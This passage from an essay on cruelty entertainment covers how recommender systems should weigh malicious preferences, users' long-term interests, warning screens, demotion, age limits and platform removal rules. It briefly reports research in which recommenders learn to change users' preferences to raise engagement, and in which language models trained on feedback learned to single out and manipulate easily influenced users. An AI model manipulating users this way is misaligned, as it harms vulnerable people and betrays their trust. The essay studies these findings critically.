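This is a very mild form of malice. A viewer with this c would give up one unit of his own welfare only if the victim lost at least 500,000. But together the viewers gain 1,000 units, twice what the victim loses, so by the machine's calculation the video should exist. Probably only a minority of people enjoy others' suffering for its own sake, but a platform with a billion users would have a million such viewers if only one user in a thousand did.

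Making the video less cruel doesn't help. When only the victim's welfare changes, the change in the total is:

change in total = change in victim's welfare × (1 + sum of all c towards her)

The million viewers' c values add up to −2, so the bracket equals −1 and every loss to the victim becomes an equal gain to the total. If she loses 5,000 units instead of 500, the total rises by 5,000 instead of 500. A machine that counts all the c values will choose the worst torture available whenever their sum is below −1.

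Across the whole population, far more people would probably be horrified by the video than would enjoy it, and their positive values would probably outweigh the negative ones. But people react only to suffering they know about, and an effective recommender would show the video to the million who enjoy it and hide it from the rest. The victim's safety also shouldn't depend on who hears about her.

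Harsanyi's exclusion amounts to setting every negative c to zero. Russell thinks designers can reasonably do this, at least for sadism and malice, though he recommends caution. The table shows the result and two cases where the exclusion makes no difference.

| Case | Victim | Viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real victim, all preferences count | −500 | +1,000 | +500 |
| Real victim, negative c set to zero | −500 | 0 | −500 |
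| Real victim, viewers enjoy only the excitement | −500 | +1,000 | +500 |
| Generated video, no victim | none | +1,000 | +1,000 |

In the third case, the viewers would be just as happy with a car chase. Their excitement is part of their own welfare, w, so setting negative c to zero leaves it in the total, and it still outweighs the victim's loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a similar problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician is trapped in great pain in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. None of them wishes him harm, but Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many are watching. So victims also need an output filter, such as a rule against showing anything made by torturing someone. Goodin also describes output filters as a useful second line of defence.

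In the last case, there is no j, no c applies to anyone, and any pleasure the viewers feel has to be part of their own welfare. Harsanyi's reason for excluding malice doesn't apply either, since nobody is asking for help in hurting a third person. Smart would accept the total of +1,000. Moore would say that pleasure in imagined pain makes things worse, and a bigger audience makes them worse still. A designer who has excluded every antisocial preference still has to choose between Smart's view and Moore's, or find other reasons for supplying or refusing the video.

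### Hard cases

A murdered man's sister may want his killer to spend decades in prison. Her desire seems antisocial because she wants someone to be worse off, but it depends on the man being guilty, as does that of the viewer who was glad to see a robber beaten. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes punishing people who break social norms from acting out of spite or envy, as players do in laboratory games when they destroy another player's money at their own expense.

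But we may not need to count the sister's satisfaction. Prison can protect other people, and their safety is already part of their own welfare. People who think murderers deserve to suffer don't usually think this depends on how many others enjoy the suffering. If it did, someone who killed a popular man would deserve a longer sentence than someone who killed a man with no family. We can therefore leave her satisfaction out and still imprison the killer, but the pleasure she would get from a video of guards beating him wouldn't count in favor of the video.

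Laughing when a rival falls is harder to classify. A tennis player who beats her rival is happy to have won, and she would be just as happy if the rival didn't mind losing. That pleasure is part of her own welfare. If she also enjoys the rival's tears, that enjoyment is malicious. Russell thinks negative altruism comes more often from envy and pride than from sadism. He says the economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

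Russell is more hesitant about excluding envy and pride than about excluding sadism, partly because they are hard to separate from affection. Suppose Alice's affection for Bob is 0.5 and her envy of him is −0.4. Her overall c is 0.1, the same as for someone who cares a little and feels no envy. A machine that removed only the envy would have to treat these two people differently, although they might behave identically. Russell also suggests that some forms of pride may be essential to self-esteem. For entertainment, it may be enough to exclude the enjoyment of serious suffering and still let people laugh at a politician who trips on a step.

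A masochist who consents to pain shows why the formula needs to measure welfare rather than pain. Suppose a session raises her welfare by 10 units, and her partner's c towards her is 0.1. He gains one unit because she is enjoying herself, so his gain isn't antisocial and needn't be excluded. If his c were −0.1, her enjoyment would reduce his, and he would prefer somebody unwilling. Her consent matters because it is evidence that she gains, but it is much weaker evidence when she depends on the income, as Raphaël Graven did.

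Horror films are the easiest of these cases. A fan wants to be frightened by a story whose characters can't actually suffer, and would be appalled to learn that the actress's screams were real. Someone who liked the film more after learning this would have an antisocial preference, even though both bought tickets to the same film.

### Objections to the exclusion

One objection is that excluding malice but not love is arbitrary. If every c counts, a child with ten relatives who each care about her with a strength of 0.2 has three times the weight of an orphan, since 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. Setting negative values to zero stops hated people from counting for less, but loved people still count for more. In reply to Harsanyi, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposes a more consistent rule, which ignores preferences about other people's welfare, kind or malicious, except where they affect the happiness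 of the person who holds them.

Under Ng's rule, the orphan no longer loses out just because fewer people wish her well. But the rule doesn't solve the problem of the million viewers, because the pleasure they feel while watching still counts as part of their own happiness. To exclude it, a designer needs a moral reason such as Harsanyi's, which isn't arbitrary for anyone who accepts that we add up people's preferences out of goodwill towards them. Smart could reply that goodwill towards the sadist includes wanting him to be happy, but we can want that without treating his pleasure in another person's pain as compensation for that pain.

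Harsanyi admitted that he had no general test for which interests are legitimate. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had tried to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests but offered no clear criterion. The lack of a test matters for envy and pride, but it matters less for pleasure in torture, which any plausible test would exclude.

A more practical objection is that nobody can read motives from behaviour. Russell gives the example of Harriet, an angry and frustrated parent who slaps her ten-year-old. A robot watching her should usually attribute the slap to anger and a lack of self-control, and not conclude that she likes hurting children. A recommender has even less evidence of motive, because it works only from clicks and viewing time.

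The system can protect people without working out each viewer's c, so this is not a serious problem. A rule against footage made by torturing someone works without any information about the audience. Where motives are uncertain, the system can also refuse to treat viewing time as a reason to show more cruelty. Neither measure requires it to label anyone a sadist, which would be unfair to the many viewers who are merely curious and could harm them if the label leaked.

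The last objection is that a system allowed to ignore cruel tastes will soon ignore tastes that are merely unpopular. A designer who finds horror or sadomasochism disgusting might call it antisocial and cite Harsanyi in support. Harsanyi's argument doesn't apply to these tastes, because it concerns people who want others to be worse off, and neither the horror fan nor the masochist's considerate partner wants that.

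People who want to control others' tastes also have preferences about other people's lives. Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a woman not read it. They suggest that his wish about her reading, however strong, may deserve less weight than his wish about his own. The same could apply to someone who never watches horror films and wants the platform to hide them from everyone else. He may mean well, so setting negative values of c to zero wouldn't exclude his wish. But a designer worried about the policing of taste has good reason to discount it.

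An AI system can give no weight to a man's wish to see a stranger hurt without trying to change that wish. Russell considers whether societies should use education, perhaps with the help of machines, to make people more altruistic and less sadistic, and urges extreme caution about doing this on a global scale. Whether the wish to see a stranger hurt is bad for the man himself is a separate question.

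The danger of policing is greater on Moore's view. If enjoying imaginary pain is bad in itself, a system has some reason to discourage it even in someone who watches generated videos alone and never harms anyone. The system would also need to know what that person was enjoying, because the same scene might only frighten another viewer. Designers who accept Moore's view would therefore have a reason to examine people's private fantasies, which Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't give them.

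## What a user's long-term interests are

A recommender can ignore cruel wishes in order to protect other people. It could also stop recommending cruel videos because they are against the viewer's long-term interests. "Long-term interests" can mean at least five things, which sometimes conflict for the same person.

Take a man called Dan, who watches videos of street fights for an hour every night. He sleeps badly afterwards and feels worse the next day, but when his sister suggests stopping, he says he wouldn't give them up. This section covers only what is good for Dan, though the men in the videos have interests too.

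### Five meanings and one man

"Long-term interests" can mean how Dan will feel about the videos later. He feels worse in the mornings, but that isn't the same as regret. People can feel awful after a night out with old friends and still be glad they went. Regret involves comparing what we did with what we could have done instead, so we would have to ask Dan whether he wishes he had spent the hour differently. His answer may depend on when we ask. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann et al., 2026) cites research in which people regretted their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. Dan may regret being tired tomorrow and, at sixty, regret not having seen his friends.

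"Long-term interests" can also mean the goals a user states. Dan has told his sister that he wants to keep the videos, though he may have said so only because he was annoyed with her. He may also have told his doctor that he wants to sleep better. If he can't have both, his stated goals don't settle what the feed should do.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests a third meaning. Frankfurt thought we are persons because we have desires about our own desires. He contrasted two drug addicts. One hates the craving and wants to be free of it, while the other is happy to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. When Dan says he wouldn't give the videos up, he may be like the happy addict, or he may have tried to stop and failed. We could ask whether he would take a pill that removed the urge. If he would refuse it, he wants to keep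 wanting the videos even though he feels worse.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have special authority. The same objection applies to the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, which treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Huckleberry Finn believes, on reflection, that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it, and his impulse is better than his considered judgement. We have a more modest reason to consult Dan's reflective self about his feed, which doesn't require deciding which self is really Dan. When he reflects, he can compare whole evenings, while his impulses respond only to the next video.

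A fourth meaning is what Dan would choose if he were well informed, which is roughly his reflective preference. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. Suppose a month without the videos would cure Dan's insomnia, and he doesn't know this. The informed Dan might advise him to quit, to watch earlier in the evening, or to carry on because the videos are worth the bad sleep. Nobody can ask the informed Dan, so a company that used this standard would have to guess, and its staff might guess that he would choose what they would choose themselves.

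Finally, some things may be good or bad for Dan regardless of what he wants. Parfit called this an "objective list" theory in *Reasons and Persons*, and he mentioned enjoying sadistic pleasure as one thing that might be on the bad list. On that view, the videos are bad for Dan if he enjoys the men's pain, even if he sleeps perfectly. If he enjoys the excitement or the fighters' skill, only the lost sleep counts against them. But someone has to write the list, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

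A company can at least ask Dan about his regrets, his goals and whether he wants to have the urge. For an adult, that makes these three meanings a better place to start than the other two.

### How often people's media use goes against their own wishes

In a 2020 experiment described in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used social media, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group cut 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. That suggests their earlier use was partly habit.

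Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily limits. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People have little reason to pay to restrict themselves unless they expect to have desires later that they would rather not have. Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

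The estimate varied widely around the average, with 22% of participants under 10 minutes a day and 13% over 100 minutes. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so Dan's contentment with his habit wouldn't be unusual. Something people use too much can still do them more good than harm. Paying people to cut back raised their well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without this help.

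The amount of time people spend may matter less than whether they meant to spend it. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly students, through 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people intended to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. If this holds for violent videos, someone who plans to watch an hour of fights and does may regret it less than someone who opens an app to answer a message and watches fights for ten minutes.

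There is much less evidence about regret over violent material. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* used a browser extension to report 3,362 YouTube videos they regretted watching. Violent or graphic content was among the most frequent categories, and YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. According to The Daily Dot, recommended videos were 40% more likely to be regretted than videos people had searched for. But according to the project's website, *YouTube Regrets*, only 1,662 of the 37,380 people who installed the extension sent these reports, and the categories cover only videos the researchers thought YouTube should not host or recommend. The figures can't show what share of people who watch violence regret it.

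Stubbs, Nicklin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the experience of viewing extreme real-world violence online*, analysed 437 Reddit comments about watching real torture, maiming or death. Some people found it intensely distressing, while others used it to feel grounded or thought it made them stronger. The researchers chose discussions to include a range of experiences, so we can't tell from the study how common each reaction is. Holman and colleagues mention people who find it hard to stop looking at graphic news images although they suspect it does them no good, a situation close to Dan's.

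In 2020, *Reactions to Unsolicited Violent, and Sexual, Explicit Media Content* called the viewing of real violent footage "heavily under-researched". Studies since then have measured fear and distress, but apparently nobody has followed people who regularly choose violent videos and asked them months later whether they wish they hadn't. Researchers wouldn't need to show anyone anything violent to find out, because a platform could ask a random sample of its viewers the next morning and again after a year.

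### When the feed changes what the user wants

Even a good survey might not show what a user's long-term interests are. Suppose Dan disliked videos of street fights two years ago and came to enjoy them after his feed kept showing them to him. If he now approves of his feed, the feed itself may have produced that approval.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out formally. In the usual model of a learning system, the system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system tries to get the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues make the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change:

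total = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here, s is the state of the world at each step t, a is the system's action, and R_θ is the score that someone in state of mind θ would give. The formula doesn't determine which θ to use.

The table shows how much this matters, using invented numbers for thirty evenings of fight videos. An evening of fights is worth −10 to Dan before he acquires the taste and +10 afterwards, and an evening without them is worth 0 either way. He acquires the taste after watching for one evening. The last column assumes that he was about to take up boxing and would have acquired the taste after ten evenings even without the videos.

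| Preferences used to judge the thirty evenings | Taste comes only from the feed | Taste would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: Dan's before the first evening | −300 | −300 |
| Current: Dan's on each evening | +280 | +280 |
| Later: Dan's at the end | +300 | +300 |
| Counterfactual: what Dan's would have been on each evening without the feed | −300 | +100 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly score each outcome by the preferences a person has at the time, which creates an incentive to change people. They prove this for a simple case in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will change him, even if its designers don't intend it to.

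Judging by later preferences is worse, because a system can then do anything to Dan as long as he ends up approving. Judging by earlier preferences avoids that problem but would hold him to tastes he has outgrown. Satisfying those preferences can also make him miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

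Counterfactual preferences are the most appealing of the four for Dan's feed, because they distinguish what the feed did to him from what boxing would have done. But nobody can observe the Dan who never had the feed. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a related rule, that a system should suggest an outing only if the user is unlikely to regret it compared with what they would have chosen alone. They could test it only on simulated travellers, partly because nobody can observe the alternative in real life. The counterfactual standard also doesn't count good influence in a system's favour, as when someone learns to love chess from an app and might never have done so otherwise.

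Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. The most cautious, which they devised themselves, lets a system act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. It would rule out the fights, since the earlier Dan objects, but in many cases it would leave doing nothing as the only option. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a feed, which has to put something at the top. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each standard either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be useful.

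The mathematics also doesn't measure whether an influence is good or bad. If we replaced the fights in the table with string quartets, every number could stay the same, but few people would object to a feed that taught Dan to like Haydn. So we need a moral judgement about the change itself. It seems relevant whether Dan knew the feed was changing his taste, whether he could easily have refused, and whether the new taste makes the rest of his life better or worse.

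Later work makes approval look even less reliable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. High average approval could therefore hide serious harm to a few people.

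Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people and propose limits on how. One limit is on conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another is that the person should endorse the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. Dan's feed would pass that second test on its own, so the test depends on separate limits on manipulation. The proposal is a sketch and doesn't work out where the limits should be. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations and warns that systems that tie people to their past preferences will fit them less well as society changes.

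Some apparent changes of preference are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Depending on the question, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average. A single request for more or fewer fight videos may likewise reflect a passing mood.

### How far ahead a user has to think

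Dan could also try to change his feed himself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much foresight this takes. The user again has two selves, but here the reflective one decides whether to watch an item and the impulsive one determines how long he stays. The system is designed to maximize viewing time. Suppose fights hold everyone's attention longer than woodworking does, and many other users truly prefer fights. A system that hasn't yet learned Dan's preferences will show him fights, and he has to turn them down to show that his preferences are different.

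Suppose a fight video is worth 5 to him and a woodworking video 6. If he accepts the fights, he gets 5 every time. If he refuses the first one and the system learns at once, he gets nothing that time and 6 every time afterwards. Over n videos, refusing is better if:

6(n − 1) > 5n, which means n > 6

Dan therefore has to care about more than six videos, counting the one in front of him. Shirali's general result is for users who give less weight to rewards the further off they are. Such a user must have an effective horizon, roughly the number of videos he takes into account, that satisfies:

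horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is the value of what the user would rather watch, and r_a is the value of the tempting alternative. A user with a shorter horizon accepts every fight, and the system keeps showing them.

If the fights were worth 3 to Dan, a horizon of just over two videos would be enough. If they were worth 5.9, he would need a horizon of more than sixty, although he would then lose only 0.1 per video by giving in. Shirali assumes that tastes stay fixed during a session. But if Dan comes to like the fights more from month to month, he will need a longer horizon, and once they are worth more than 6 to him, he will have no reason to steer the feed away from them.

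A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose the nuisance takes 0.5 off Dan's payoff, and he watches fights for twice as long as woodworking. In Shirali's model, he can then press the button and still watch the fight about half the time. The first step is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 instead of nothing, and the horizon he needs falls from six videos to four.

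The model assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the system has full information about their strategies. Real users probably find steering harder. Many don't know that a pause counts as interest, and the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. The model also assumes that Dan really wants woodworking, but the five meanings leave that question open.

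### The case against paternalism

Suppose a company decides that fight videos are bad for Dan and stops recommending them. Dan could reply that his evenings are his own business. Mill opposed forcing people to do things for their own good partly because they usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else does. The company might, for example, think the videos keep Dan awake, when in fact he watches them to get through nights when he can't sleep.

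The company's staff may also mistake their own tastes for his interests. Stubbs and colleagues cite Australian research on people who watch street fights on Facebook. Some viewers found the videos nostalgic, or saw in them a code of masculinity under which men admire a clean fight and despise anyone who attacks an unconscious man. Someone from a different background might see only brutality, yet not object to an opera that ends in a stabbing.

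There is also reason to distrust companies in particular as moral guardians, because they earn money from attention and users can't vote them out. A company allowed to decide which fights are good for Dan might go on to decide which politics or religion is good for him. It might also conclude that he needs more of its own products.

The usual reply is that every ranking involves a choice, and Dan didn't choose the order of his feed. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which structure people's interactions are "never neutral", because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Ranking by predicted viewing time favours Dan's impulses over his plans, and even showing the newest posts first favours accounts that post constantly.

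This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that engagement ranking leaves people free and every alternative interferes with them. But having to choose an order doesn't entitle a company to rank by its own theory of the good life. It can rely instead on what Dan says he regrets or wants. Mill's objection applies with much more force if the company removes fights for Dan's own good than if it only stops recommending them, because he can still search for fights that aren't recommended. Where the fights harm the men in them, the company has a reason to act that doesn't depend on Dan's interests.

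### Keeping a resolution, and children

Helping Dan keep his own resolution is much easier to defend than imposing one on him. Suppose that in March he asks the feed not to show him fights after eleven at night, but one night in April he asks for one at half past eleven. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Both requests are hers, but the earlier one deserves some extra weight because she made it to bind her later self. If the assistant could never release her, though, she would be stuck with a rule she might have good reason to drop.

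A short delay is a reasonable compromise. Some participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment could extend their limits only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes, on the theory that a temptation fades faster than a real change of mind. If Dan had set himself a rule and still wanted the fight after the wait, or cancelled the rule the next morning, the system should let him. So far he has made no such rule. A system can ask whether he wants one, but it has nothing to enforce if he says no.

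These arguments are about adults, and Mill excluded children from his principle. Allcott and colleagues' participants were all at least 18, with an average age of 34. They suggest that adolescents may not yet have well-formed preferences about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for limits. A thirteen-year-old with Dan's habit may not have resolved to change it, so someone else has to decide. Parents are usually better placed to do that than a company because they know the child, but they often can't see the child's feed.

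What is good for someone regardless of what they want therefore matters much more for children. Some of these goods, such as sleep, are uncontroversial. Feinberg argued that a child also has a right to an "open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the child will want to make later. A feed that gives a thirteen-year-old a strong taste for cruelty before he can judge it may do that. But hiding all real violence from him until he turns eighteen would also leave him badly prepared to choose for himself, so the protection should loosen as he gets older.

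## What recommender systems should do

A recommender system should stop showing street fights to a user who asks it to. Following such requests is the mildest response a platform has to cruelty entertainment. It doesn't protect the people in the videos, or a user who comes across a killing before asking to avoid such videos. Warning screens, demotion, age limits, withheld payments and removal protect more people, but they also do more harm when a platform misjudges a video.

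### Settings and buttons

Instagram has had a sensitive-content setting since 2022. CBS News, which investigated gore on the app in 2025, reports that users can choose to see "less", "standard" or "more", but not none. The setting affects only posts that Instagram's software has flagged. CBS looked at about 40 accounts with many flagged videos and found unflagged clips beside flagged ones with nearly identical content. Dodge and colleagues found that only 13% of Canadian teenagers who had seen real violence or gore had changed an app's settings to see less of it.

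A button on the video itself gives the system more precise information, if people press it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app where users can reject or report a video. About 29% of users did so at least once. Of those, 60% rejected at most one video in a thousand, or no more than four for someone who watched the median of 4,623. They had watched about as much of the rejected videos as of the others, so viewing time alone wouldn't have identified the unwanted ones. About 8% of these users later saw a video they had rejected.

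De Toni and colleagues propose that users set a cap on unwanted videos, for instance 1% of recommendations. The software scores every candidate video and drops those below a threshold. It chooses the threshold from n past records, raising it until:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ cap

Here R is the share of recommended videos that users rejected in those records. With 999 records and a cap of 1%, R can be at most about 0.9%. The difference is a safety margin for the next user, whose reactions are unknown. The guarantee holds on average if future users behave like past ones, so a particular person might still reject more than 1% of the videos recommended to them. A strict cap can also leave too few videos to fill the feed. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not rejected, which could get dull.

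The cap counts only videos that somebody rejected, so it does little for people who are disturbed by a video but scroll past without rejecting it. Because rejections are so rare, each one probably stands for many that users never made. When a user rejects a video of a beating, the platform should therefore stop recommending beatings until the user says otherwise. It should also let users turn off real gore entirely.

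### Warning screens

Instagram's warning screens carry a general notice that the video may contain graphic or violent content. Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia have tested whether people use such screens to avoid distressing material. In two studies reported in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, 80 to 85% of participants wanted to uncover a screened image or did uncover it. In *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024), participants saw a series of screened images placed among neutral and pleasant ones. Most uncovered the first screened image, and many went on to uncover more.

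People may behave differently in a study than on their own phones, so Victoria Bridgland and two colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a week-long diary of the warnings they came across. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still looked at the material, and said they did so out of curiosity. Across all these studies, people with more symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely than others to avoid the material.

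Warning screens mostly fail to stop people from looking, but they can still be useful for giving people a choice. The 15 to 20% who left the image covered would otherwise have seen it. The choice is hardly an informed one, though, because Instagram uses the same notice for a fist fight as for a fatal industrial accident. The notice's vagueness may also make people curious, and Bridgland told CBS that a caption describing the video could satisfy some of that curiosity. Adding captions seems worth doing, since software that can flag a video can often describe it too.

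The result for vulnerable people is more worrying, though symptoms of depression may not predict which images will upset someone. It would help to ask people the next day whether they were glad they looked. In the meantime, a recommender shouldn't treat a tap on a warning screen as a request for similar images, because the person who tapped didn't know what was behind it.

### Demotion

Meta's *Taking action* describes the company's policy as "remove, reduce and inform". "Reduce" means demoting posts, which Meta sometimes does to posts that don't quite break its rules. Demotion suits footage that some people have good reason to look for but that nobody should come across by accident. Platforms might worry that demotion will reduce engagement, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

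*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) models a feedback loop like the one Lerman described, in which even a slight liking for one kind of video leads the system to recommend more and more of it. The researchers then tested demoting videos with borderline nudity on a large video recommender at Facebook, but only for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2%.

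That is surprising if, as Zuckerberg claimed, people engage more with posts closer to the limit of what a platform allows. Perhaps these users, like the guest with the bowl of crisps, had already had more than they wanted. Facebook's summary doesn't say how many people took part or for how long.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, reports the opposite result for toxic posts. The researchers' browser extension hid such posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. The extension wasn't limited to people who had already seen a lot of toxic material, which may partly explain the difference.

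Two other experiments tested how changing a feed affects its users. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues reordered people's feeds on X for ten days. They moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents, or support for undemocratic practices, up for some people and down for others. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that replaced the usual ranking on an Indian platform with randomly chosen posts. People shared fewer toxic posts, but mainly because they looked at fewer posts overall.

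These trials show that reordering a feed can change what people see, and sometimes how they feel, within days. But their effect sizes are weak evidence about cruelty entertainment. Feeling warmer towards the other political party is different from feeling more sympathy for someone being beaten, and a video of a beating may hold attention better than an insult does. Demoting a video of a beating could therefore reduce engagement more than demoting an insult, though beatings are presumably a small part of most people's feeds.

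Lost engagement is also a weak objection to demoting a video when somebody caused the suffering in it for an audience, because demotion gives the maker less reason to film another.

### Putting a price on harm

A platform could build this trade-off into its ranking formula. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, three of whom worked at Meta, studied a recommender that never shows harmful items itself. At each step, the user either clicks on something it recommends or looks for something on their own, which might be harmful. A feed of permitted fight videos whose users sometimes visit gore sites would fit this description. The system tries to maximise:

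value = C − λH

C is the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation, and H is the chance that they end up with something harmful. λ is the number of clicks the platform would give up to prevent one harmful choice. If h is the share of the user's independent choices that are harmful, then H = (1 − C)h, and the formula becomes:

value = C(1 + λh) − λh

If the harm term h is the same for every feed, the feed with the most clicks, C, has the highest value, however large the penalty weight λ is. A company could therefore add a severe penalty for harm and still get the feed that maximises clicks.

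The penalty matters when recommendations change what people look for. The table uses invented numbers for two feeds, with λ set to 2.

| | Street fights | Woodworking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click (C) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Harmful share of the user's own choices (h), if tastes stay fixed | 5% | 5% |
| Value | 0.780 | 0.725 |
| Harmful share (h), if tastes follow the feed | 30% | 5% |
| Value | 0.680 | 0.725 |

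If the feed shapes people's tastes, woodworking is the better recommendation whenever λ is above about 1.05. Chee and colleagues tested their method in a simulation based on real film ratings, using parental guidance to decide which films were harmful. Their method did up to 77% better than simpler ones at combining clicks with low harm.

Nobody knows whether watching fights raises h. The closest direct test, on teenage boys and pornography, found no growing taste for violent material. The formula also leaves out the victims, and adding them as another term would bring back the problem of the million viewers. Before ranking anything, a platform should exclude material made by hurting someone, and it should apply a penalty like λ only to what remains. The size of λ is a moral judgement, and publishing it, as X published its ranking weights, would at least let outsiders dispute it.

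### Age limits

Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X restrict some violent material to adults, but a child can give a false date of birth. A school counsellor in Utah told CBS that some fourth graders, who are usually nine or ten, were joking about violent videos they had seen on Instagram, which doesn't allow anyone under 13.

Since September 2024, Instagram has put teenagers into accounts that default to the "less" setting for sensitive content. In October 2025, Meta expanded the range of material it hides from them, which includes images of dead bodies and dying animals. It says it aims to hide graphic content from teenagers entirely, even if someone they follow shares it.

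This makes sense for a thirteen-year-old but is too strict for a seventeen-year-old trying to follow a war. The limits should be tighter on recommendations than on searches, because few teenagers who see violence have searched for it. A platform could stop recommending real violence to anyone under 18 and still let older teenagers find news footage behind a descriptive warning.

### Payments

Meta says it restricts how much people can earn from violent content, but CBS found that many make money from it in other ways. More than a dozen people who run gore accounts on Instagram said it was easy to make thousands of dollars. Gambling sites, cryptocurrency apps and pornography agencies that can't advertise through Meta pay them for promotions or buy their accounts. A 22-year-old student with more than 40 of these accounts claimed to have made $250,000 in a year, and showed CBS records of transfers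 worth nearly $60,500.

These people sell access to their audience, so ending official payments does little while the platform keeps recommending them to new followers. Meta's policy is not to recommend violent content, yet CBS identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram had suggested to users after it had flagged some of the accounts' posts. The student also runs a page of Bible quotes and another about orange cats, but says the violent ones do best. If Instagram stopped recommending the violent accounts, he would presumably put more effort into his other pages.

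Cutting off the income of a man who films himself torturing monkeys would protect more victims than cutting off the income of someone who mostly reposts videos that are already popular on Instagram. Platforms should therefore look hardest for people who make videos of their own cruelty, and withdraw payments and recommendations from their entire accounts.

### What the removal rules turn on

The platforms' rules differ most on what they remove. X's *Violent Content* (2025) is dated February 2025. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* and YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* are undated. TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026) announced new rules effective 24 September 2026. The table uses the previous version, in force from 13 September 2025, so some details may have changed.

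| Platform | What the rule mainly turns on | The car-park beating | Torture of an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | How graphic the images are, and whether the person posting them enjoys the suffering | Warning screen and adults only if the attack could kill or the victim is held down; removed if the caption also enjoys it | Warning screen and adults only; removed if a comment explicitly enjoys it |
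| YouTube | Whether the uploader means to shock or disgust, and what context the video gives | Removed, unless it has news or educational context | Removed, with possible exceptions for documentaries |
| TikTok | How graphic the images are, whether they are real, and whether the public has an interest in them | Adults only, and not recommended | Removed; graphic documentary footage may stay but is not recommended |
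| X | How graphic the images are, and whether the post carries a warning or glorifies the violence | Allowed with a warning | Removed, unless it is newsworthy and carries a warning |

Rules about graphic detail are the easiest to apply consistently, but they treat a war report the same as a joke that uses the same images. They also miss humiliation that leaves no visible injury.

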